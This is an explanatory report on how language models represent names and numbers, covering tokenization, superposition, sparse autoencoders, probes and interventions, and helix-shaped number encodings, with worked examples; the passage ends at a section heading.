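# How language models represent numbers and names: single features or distributed codes

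## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Any information the model can use about the year 1867 or the physicist Marie Curie must be present in these activations, and the field of interpretability tries to work out how it is represented. One internal unit might respond only to Marie Curie. Or many units might each respond to something broader, such as physicists or people from Warsaw, so that only their combination identifies her. A number such as 1867 could also be represented in either way.

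How a language model stores names and numbers affects how easily people can read the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool that turns an activation into a short list of units with English labels. If the model stores a name or a year in one place, a single label can identify it; otherwise, the reader has to piece it together from several parts, some of which may be missing from the list. This section uses the sentence "Marie Curie was born in 1867" to explain activations, features and SAEs.

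### From text to tokens

Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains as a form of compression. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words get their own token. Rare words and many surnames are split into pieces, so "Curie" may well reach the model as "Cur" and "ie".

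The resulting tokens for numbers are haphazard. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. Developers have therefore imposed rules by hand. Some use one token per digit, which gives each digit a fixed form. Others give every number of up to three digits its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that this second approach shortens sequences and reduces the computation needed to run the model, but requires a large numeric vocabulary. The table combines the survey by Singh and Strouse with the 2026 paper's entry for Qwen and the check of Llama 3.1 8B in *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to a language model.

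| Rule for numbers | Models | "1867" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding, no special rule | GPT-3, GPT-J, OLMo (2024) | whatever pieces the vocabulary holds |
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen | 1, 8, 6, 7 |
| Chunks of three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | 186, 7 |

When digits are chunked from the left, a token's value depends on the digits that come later. The token "186" stands for 1,860 in "1867" but 186,000 in "186712". Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, first in plain form and then with commas, which force the chunks to line up from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% without commas to 97.8% with them. In plain problems whose answer was longer than either of the numbers added, accuracy was only 8.25%, and every wrong answer of the right length had an error in the fourth digit, the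 first after a token boundary. Researchers looking for "the feature for 1867" in a model of this kind therefore have to specify which token they are examining, because at "186" the model has not yet received the 7.

### The residual stream

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the processing that follows as a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current vector at each token position and adds the result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one token after one layer is an example of an activation. The middle layers are roughly the central third of the model's layers.

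A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. In its simplest form a neuron does this:

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a function that is zero or nearly zero for negative inputs. The neuron fires when $\mathbf{x}$ contains enough of the pattern $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, and then writes the fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ into the stream, scaled by how strongly it fired. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

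A token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so at "Marie" the model cannot yet tell Marie Curie from Marie Antoinette. The last token of the name is the first position where all the pieces are available. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how a model combines pieces at that position. They split single-token words into pieces and compared the late-layer activation at the last piece with the one for the intact word. Llama 2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the later activation was close to that of "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, which share their last piece, this replacement closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder"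 and "food", replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings forward a signal from the earlier pieces, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Across twelve models, this process was concentrated in the first 6 to 30% of layers.

The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it excludes names that the tokenizer always splits. The test words also did not include numbers. The evidence for names is less direct. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes, partly based on earlier studies, that the first stage of processing joins neighbouring tokens of one entity, such as a first and last name. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which early layers built a joint representation of "Beats Music". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that in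 Llama 2-7B, attention to a word's earlier pieces is unusually high in layers 1 and 2 and then drops, which is consistent with early layers joining tokens. By the middle layers, the last token of "Marie Curie" probably represents the whole name, but nobody has shown this for names as precisely as Busigin and Pinter did for ordinary words.

### Directions and superposition

A direction is a unit vector in activation space. Projecting an activation onto it, by taking the dot product, gives one number. If that number is high when the text concerns a scientist and low otherwise, the model represents "scientist" linearly, and the property is a feature of the model. Features need not line up with single coordinates. There is no reason to expect this in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. Features are more likely to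 line up with individual MLP neurons, because the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

Neurons that respond to only one feature are rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

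Take a space of two dimensions and three properties: the text concerns a scientist, a city, or a year. Three directions cannot all stand at right angles in a plane, but they can lie 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only "scientist" is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If "scientist" and "city" are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reading gives the right two properties at half their strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and none of the properties can be recovered.

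The arrangement is therefore useful only if properties rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active at once, the network kept only the two most important. As features became sparser, it stored more of them but with some interference, meaning that one active feature also looks like weak activity in others. Particular people and years are sparse in this sense, since most text mentions neither Curie nor 1867. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

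### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations, usually from one place in one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which accompanies a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

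The activation $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $M$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry in a dictionary of directions, and the non-negative number $f_i$ is how much of that direction the SAE finds in $\mathbf{x}$. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned entries latents and reserve "feature" for the property inside the model. This distinction is useful because a latent may not match any feature.

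Training has to keep $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ while leaving most of the $f_i$ at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Top-k SAEs enforce sparsity differently: they keep the $k$ largest entries of $\mathbf{f}$ and set the others to zero. The Gemma Scope SAEs set to zero every entry below a threshold that they learn for each latent, and their penalty counts the entries that remain.

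The three directions from the plane can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the encoder uses these directions with a bias of −0.1 each, the decoder has no bias, and the activation is $\mathbf{x}$ = (1, 0.2). The encoder computes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the first latent and about −0.43 and −0.77 for the other two, which become zero. The reconstruction is 0.9 times $\mathbf{d}_1$, or (0.9, 0). It differs from $\mathbf{x}$ by (0.1, 0.2), so the reconstruction error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.09, for a loss of 0.14. A top-k rule with $k$ = 1 would select the same latent.

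The number of active latents, often written L0, is 1 here. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error over many tokens to the average error from always guessing the mean activation. If the mean were zero and this token typical, it would be 1 − 0.05/1.04, or about 95%. The reconstruction omits the second coordinate, 0.2, entirely. This omission lowers variance explained only slightly, even if the model uses that coordinate to tell Curie from another scientist.

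Real SAEs leave more of the activation unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained share, up to 35%, does not show how much the missing part affects the model's predictions, so Lieberum and colleagues also replaced the original activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the predictions became. They worsened more for reconstructions of the residual stream than for those of attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

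### From latents to an explanation

Training a sparse autoencoder produces unlabeled directions. To label a latent, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect passages where the latent fires, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages for each latent, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, at an estimated cost of 200 dollars per million latents. Some pipelines also include counterexamples. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not.

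A latent's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often gives a concise, specific label that fits those examples but misses the rest of the latent's activity, while sampling evenly from weak to strong can give a label too broad to be useful. For example, a latent whose top passages all mention Curie may fire more weakly on other chemists, and the label "Marie Curie" would hide that. Liu and Deng (2026) also object, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, that activating passages are evidence only about when a latent fires, which its encoder weights determine, and not about what it contributes to the reconstructed stream, which its decoder direction determines.

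Pipelines also score their labels, for instance by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in new passages fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined such tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest token was exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and under a more cautious assumption about them this rule scored 0.880. The judges showed no sign of relying on the middle position, but only a few items could have revealed it. Although the labels may still be good, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that they are.

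An SAE-based explanation of one activation is a list of its active latents, each with a label and a strength. For the last token of "Marie Curie", the list might begin with "radioactivity and its discoverers" at 6.2, "women in science" at 3.8 and "French surnames" at 1.5, followed by many weaker entries (the labels and figures are invented). Whether such a list identifies anyone depends on how strictly one reads the labels. Templeton and colleagues gave their model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five strongest latents at the final token, and had a person judge whether any label specifically indicated the concept. A label for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed. They also note that the reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital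 city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The list is harder to interpret if the SAE splits one feature across several latents (feature splitting), or if a general latent fails to activate on cases covered by a more specific one (feature absorption).

Suppose someone has never seen the sentence and has only two such lists, one from the last token of "Marie Curie" and one from the last token of "1867". Could they tell from the labels and strengths that the person is Curie rather than another physicist of her time, and that the year is 1867 rather than 1866 or just some date in the nineteenth century?

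## What "distributed" and "single-feature" mean, and how to tell them apart

Whether the two lists identify Curie and 1867 depends on how the model encodes them. People usually call any code other than one unit per item "distributed", so the word covers several codes. To see how they differ, suppose a model has to tell apart the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the text contains 67.

### Three codes for the numbers 0 to 99

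The model could give every number its own direction, $\mathbf{e}_0$ to $\mathbf{e}_{99}$, so that one of 100 features is active at a time. It could instead use ten directions for the tens digit, $\mathbf{t}_0$ to $\mathbf{t}_9$, and ten for the ones digit, $\mathbf{u}_0$ to $\mathbf{u}_9$. The activation for 67 is then $\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_7$, with two of 20 features active. Or it could place each number at an angle on a few circles. With a large circle that takes 100 numbers to go round and a small one that takes 10, the activation has four coordinates:

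$$\mathbf{a}(n) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

Assume that the directions in the number code and the digit code are at right angles and have length 1. Assume also that later layers take the dot product of the activation with each number's vector and choose the number with the highest score. The table shows what happens if a researcher sets one unit to zero.

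| Code | Scores for 67 before removal | Unit removed | Result for 67 | Other numbers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per number | 67 gets 1, all others 0 | "67" | all 100 numbers tie at 0 | none |
| One feature per digit and place | 67 gets 2, the 18 numbers sharing one digit get 1 | "6 in the tens place" | the ten numbers ending in 7 tie at 1 | the rest of the sixties |
| Angles on two circles | 67 gets 2, the closest rivals 1.81 | cosine on the large circle | 77 wins | most |

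In the circle code, 67 still scores 1.77 after the removal, but 77 scores higher, at 1.87, because its sine on the large circle is further from zero. The numbers 25 and 75 lose nothing, since their cosine on that circle is already zero. Removing the whole small circle leaves 67 only 0.002 ahead of 66 and 68, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Removing the whole large circle leaves only the last digit. In all three codes, removing one unit can make the model fail on 67, but the codes differ in what information about 67 remains and which other numbers are affected.

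### Four meanings of "distributed"

A number can be spread over several neurons and still have a single feature. Suppose three neurons fire with strengths (0.6, 0.8, 0) for 67, (0.8, 0, 0.6) for 68 and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for 69. Each neuron fires for two numbers, so none of them identifies 67 on its own. But the projections of the three activations onto 67's direction are 1, 0.48 and 0.48, so an SAE latent that reads this direction with a bias of −0.5 fires only for 67. Zeroing the first neuron lowers 67's projection to 0.64, which is still the highest of the three. A researcher who tests only neurons might conclude that no single unit matters, even though a single direction identifies 67.

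A number may also be spread over several latents. In the digit code, "6 in the tens place" and "7 in the ones place" each have a clear meaning, but only the pair identifies 67. On a circle, the information lies along a curve in a two-dimensional subspace, and no single direction gives the angle. For instance, 67 and 33 have the same cosine on the large circle. An SAE may need many latents to cover such a curve, and its output then looks like several features.

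Finally, identity may be spread over token positions. Llama 3.1 receives 1867 as "186" and "7", and each position could have a clean latent for its own token while neither has one for the year. A later token may also hold only a pointer to an earlier one. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses such "ID" vectors, which encode information by reference and have no meaning in terms of the input.

### Grandmother cells, composition and superposition

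Neuroscientists have long had a similar argument about brains. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a 1969 lecture at MIT, in which Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, defines it as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Several neurons may respond to the same grandmother, so losing one need not erase the representation of her. Under the standard definition of a distributed representation, which *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* quotes in order to oppose it, a concept corresponds to a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent more than one concept.

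The best-known candidates for grandmother cells are neurons in human patients that fired for different pictures of one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry, and for the celebrity's written name. Barwich reports that the researchers rejected the label, partly because cells that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same sitcom. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) objects that they had tested only a few hundred pictures, so nobody knows how selective the cells were. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* adds that if only one neuron among billions responded to Aniston, an electrode would hardly ever hit it, so there must be more of them. Researchers can record every neuron in a language model, so this last argument doesn't apply there, but untested stimuli are still a problem. A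 neuron that fires for "Marie Curie" in every test prompt might also fire for Pierre Curie, if no prompt mentions him.

Each unit in the digit code is easy to interpret on its own, but no single unit identifies a number, so the code does not fit neatly on either side of this debate. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the traditional idea of distributed representation mixes two different strategies, composition and superposition. In composition, features with their own meanings combine to describe an item, as digits do. In superposition, items share neurons without sharing any meaning. For example, seven on-off neurons have 128 possible patterns, enough to give each number from 0 to 99 its own arbitrary pattern.

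Olah separates the two by asking what a later neuron could pick out with a linear function. From the one-per-number code it can select any set of numbers. From the digit code it can select the sixties, or all numbers ending in 7, but it cannot select 67 and 41 while rejecting 61 and 47, because

$$(\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_7) + (\mathbf{t}_4 + \mathbf{u}_1) = (\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_1) + (\mathbf{t}_4 + \mathbf{u}_7)$$

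and any linear function therefore gives both pairs the same total. For the same reason, an activation that contained 67 and 41 at once would look just like one that contained 61 and 47. From the arbitrary seven-neuron patterns, a linear function cannot in general select even the sixties.

The two strategies compete for space. According to Olah, $m$ on-off neurons can store about $m$ features that combine freely, or a number of items exponential in $m$ if the items never combine. A model can mix the two strategies when only some combinations occur. For example, a number has only one tens digit, so the directions for the ten possible tens digits can overlap, and the 20 features for tens and ones digits fit into fewer than 20 dimensions. Whether 67 has its own feature depends on whether the model composes it from parts. Superposition alone doesn't settle this, since either whole numbers or digits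 can be in superposition.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Many SAE researchers have hoped that a long enough list of labelled features would describe a model completely. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates this hope into several claims. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong one is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak hypothesis well supported and doubts the rest.

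One of his arguments is that if a model represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a wide SAE may learn the nine combinations instead. He compares this to Borges's character Funes, who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. An SAE's training loss could lead to the same result with digits. Two digit latents, each with strength 1, reconstruct 67 at a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along $\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_7$ gives the same reconstruction with strength $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with room for 100 number latents would therefore lower its loss by learning a latent for 67, even though the model builds 67 from digits.

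Smith also questions whether every variable in a computation has a meaning in terms of the input or output. A loop counter has a clear role in a program but makes sense only to someone who knows how the program works. Some knowledge may also be tacit, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because of a long tree search, without representing the reasons anywhere. A language model might similarly rank 67 above 41 through many small computations, with no feature for the comparison.

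*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most direct reply. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from one fixed dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It proves that no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer features in total needs at least twice as many per input. The theory also predicts that larger SAEs keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. This is good evidence that latents don't merely break into smaller pieces as SAEs grow, although it does not come from the middle layers of a model that generates text.

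However, the theorem does not apply to numbers, because it requires every group of $K$ features to occur together on some inputs, and no number has both 6 and 4 in the tens place. For the digit code, a dictionary with one feature for each of the 100 whole numbers also reconstructs the activations exactly, and it uses one feature per input instead of two. Researchers cannot rule out either dictionary by measuring how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs the activations, so they need other tests.

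### Linear probes and sparse probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. A probe for "is this 67?" succeeds in the number, digit and circle codes, although only the number code has a feature for 67. Within each code, all numbers have vectors of equal length, so 67's vector has a higher dot product with itself than with any other. With 67's vector as the weights, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.9 respectively separate 67 from the other 99 numbers. The number code can also be mistaken for a digit code, because a probe for "the tens digit is 6" succeeds by adding up the features for 60 to 69, although the model has no feature for that digit. Olah makes the same point about a probe for "red" in a code with one neuron per coloured shape.

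A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the direction, because success only shows that the information is present (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that the probe may even have memorised each word's identity. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

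Experiments have found gaps of this kind between reading a property and changing behaviour. In Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) could read a property along one direction in layers 0 to 15, but intervening on that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements down into SAE latents. Intervening on latents chosen partly for how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as intervening on the latents closest to the probe's direction.

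A k-sparse probe shows more about how many units encode a value, because it can use only $k$ neurons or latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) selects them by training a probe on all latents with a penalty on large weights, then keeping the $k$ latents with the largest weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) takes the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative prompts. The researcher then raises $k$ and measures how the score changes. For example, the probe can identify 67 exactly with $k = 1$ if the SAE has one latent per number, but needs $k = 2$ if it has latents for individual digits instead.

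At $k = 1$, though, the digit latent may look better than it is. "7 in the ones place" fires for 67 and for nine other numbers. If half the examples in a test set are 67 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99 numbers, this latent alone gives an accuracy of 95%. If the negative examples contain no numbers at all, a latent for "any number" would reach 100%. The negatives therefore have to include numbers similar to the target, such as 66 and 17. Common benchmarks often test much broader properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), for instance, tests the best latent and the best 50 on tasks such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. A good score on these tasks is little evidence that latents identify individual numbers or people.

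The curve also depends on the SAE, so a need for several latents may come from the SAE rather than the model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how well latents matched 15 concepts in images and reviews, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For pictures of tench, a fish, using five latents of a standard SAE raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. Standard SAEs did best with several latents for 13 of the 15 concepts, but when the comparison included top-k SAEs, a single top-k latent gave the best result for 12 of them.

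Precision and recall help explain why one latent falls short. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are on the target, and recall is the share of the target's occurrences on which the latent fires. Composition typically gives high recall and low precision. Over equally frequent numbers, for example, "7 in the ones place" has a recall of 100% for 67 but a precision of only 10%. Feature splitting gives high precision and low recall. If one latent fires for 67 as an age and another for 67 as a score, and both uses are equally common, each has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Two such latents may share a decoder direction yet never fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can disagree completely, so anyone who claims that two latents are "the same"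 has to state which similarity they mean.

A latent with perfect precision and recall for 67 is enough on its own to identify 67 from an activation. In this report, that counts as a single-feature representation at the level of latents. But it is only weak evidence that the model itself treats 67 as one unit, because the SAE is biased toward representing whole numbers rather than pairs of digits.

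### Ablation, injection and swapping

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. In ablation, they set a unit to zero to test whether the model needs it to use a number. If the model then fails on 67 but not on 41, the unit might stand for 67, for a tens digit of 6 or for a ones digit of 7. The numbers 61 and 17 are better controls than 41 because each shares a digit with 67. If ablation has no effect, there may be a second copy of the unit, as Gross noted for grandmother cells, or the information may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

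Ablating a latent also differs from ablating its direction. Suppose the model uses digits, but the SAE has learned a latent along $\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_7$ that fires only for 67. Setting that latent to zero erases 67 and leaves every other number intact, just as in a one-per-number code. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies how models represent cause and effect, instead projects a direction out of the activation whether or not any latent fires. Doing this for all numbers shows that the model uses digits. The lead of 61 over its closest rival falls from 1 to 0.5, because 61 shares $\mathbf{t}_6$ with the removed direction. In a one-per-number code, 61 would not change.

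Some studies multiply an activation by a negative number instead of setting it to zero. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) does this to single MLP neurons in its search for neurons that represent named entities. In the digit code, multiplying the tens feature of 67 by −3 gives 67 a score of −2, while 17 gets 1. This creates evidence against 67, whereas removing the feature would only leave 67 tied with 17. A strong effect from a negative multiplier therefore shows that the neuron can block recall, which is a weaker finding than showing that recall fails without the neuron.

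Injection tests sufficiency. The researcher activates a unit in a prompt that does not mention the number and checks whether the model behaves as if it did. In the number code, switching on "67" in an empty activation is enough. In the digit code, switching on "6 in the tens place" produces a tie between all ten sixties. But if the starting activation already contains a 7 in the ones place, that one feature appears to produce the whole number, so a claim of sufficiency has to specify the starting activation. Yona and colleagues start from the average activation over many entities, so their test shows whether a neuron can steer the model from a generic entity to a particular one, not whether it can build the entity from nothing. Injection can also work through a unit that the model rarely uses without intervention, so they combine it with ablation and with injections of other entities' neurons.

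In swapping, the researcher runs two prompts that differ only in the number, say 67 and 41, and copies part of one activation into the other. If the model has one feature per number, replacing the feature for 67 with the one for 41 turns 67 into 41. In the digit code, copying the tens features from 41 into the activation for 67 gives 47. In the circle code, copying the large circle from 41 gives 37, the number ending in 7 that is closest to 41. One pair of prompts can therefore distinguish all three codes, if the researcher already knows which directions to copy.

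Swaps can also show which token positions hold information about a number. Llama 3.1 splits 1867 into "186" and "7", and 1947 into "194" and "7". If copying the activation at "7" from a prompt about 1947 into one about 1867 makes the model treat 1867 as 1947, the activation at "7" must carry information about the earlier digits. If nothing changes, later positions may get "186" directly from its own position.

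## How models encode numbers: circles, digits and magnitude

To swap one part of a number's activation for another, researchers first have to find the directions that encode that part. They do this by collecting the activations of many numbers and looking for patterns. Two earlier findings suggested that these patterns are periodic. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on clock-like addition, where sums wrap around, place numbers on circles. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found periodic components (Fourier features) in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on ordinary addition. A Fourier feature of period $T$ places the number $n$ on a circle, like the two in the circle code for 67, at the coordinates $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$.

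### A helix for the numbers up to 99

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three general language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360, each of which is a single token, and recorded the residual stream after layer 0. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each period, showed peaks at 2, 5 and 10. From 0 to 99, the main axis of variation also rose almost in a straight line with the number's size. At 100 it jumped, so GPT-J seems to keep three-digit numbers in a different region. For the numbers up to 99, they proposed the formula

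$$\mathbf{h}(a) = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{b}(a), \qquad \mathbf{b}(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{b}(a)$ is a list of nine values and $\mathbf{C}$ is a matrix with nine columns, each a vector in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a spring. This formula combines one line with four circles. The authors chose the period of 100 partly by assuming that a model that represents decimal numbers would use it, because they did not trust their Fourier transform at long periods.

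For the number 36, the nine values are

$$\mathbf{b}(36) = (36,\ \ 1,\ 0,\ \ 0.31,\ 0.95,\ \ -0.81,\ -0.59,\ \ -0.64,\ 0.77)$$

The four pairs after the 36 correspond to angles of 0°, 72°, 216° and 129.6°. On the circle of period 10, each step of one is 36°, so 216° means that the last digit is 6. The circles of periods 5 and 2 together also determine the last digit. The angle of 72° on the circle of period 5 means a remainder of 1, so the last digit is 1 or 6, and 0° on the circle of period 2 means that the number is even, so it must be 6.

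The rough size comes from the line or from the circle of period 100, where consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart. This estimate can be somewhat wrong without causing an error. If noise shifts it from 36 to 33, the answer is still 36, because that is the closest number to 33 that ends in 6. The line alone would not be precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

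To fit the helix, they gave the models problems of the form "a+b=" and took the activation at the token for $a$ in each layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these activations to the 100 directions along which they varied most, then found $\mathbf{C}$ by linear regression. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the model's answers. These results suggest that the fit was not due to chance, which was a risk with nine functions and only 100 numbers.

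A good fit shows only that the activations lie near a helix, so the researchers also tested whether GPT-J uses it. Suppose the model is computing 52+17, and a researcher replaces the activation at "52" with the helix's prediction for 36. If the helix contains what the model needs, the score (logit) of the answer 53 should rise. In the best layer for each method, inserting the real activation raised the matching answer's logit by an average of 8.34 over 100 pairs of problems, and inserting the helix's prediction raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The first nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so the line contributes little to addition. Removing the helix's directions from the activation harmed the answers about as much as removing the whole activation.

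How much the helix explains depends on the task. It recovered 95% of the effect of the real activation for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5 and 68% for solving "x−a=0". The nine principal components did better than the helix on the last two tasks and on division by 5. GPT-J's activations therefore also contain information about numbers in a form other than the helix, and the model uses it in some tasks.

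In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. The inputs of these neurons also rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so each neuron responds to many numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the input number passed the same test, but the helix of the sum explained less of the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama adds somewhat differently.

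### One circle per digit

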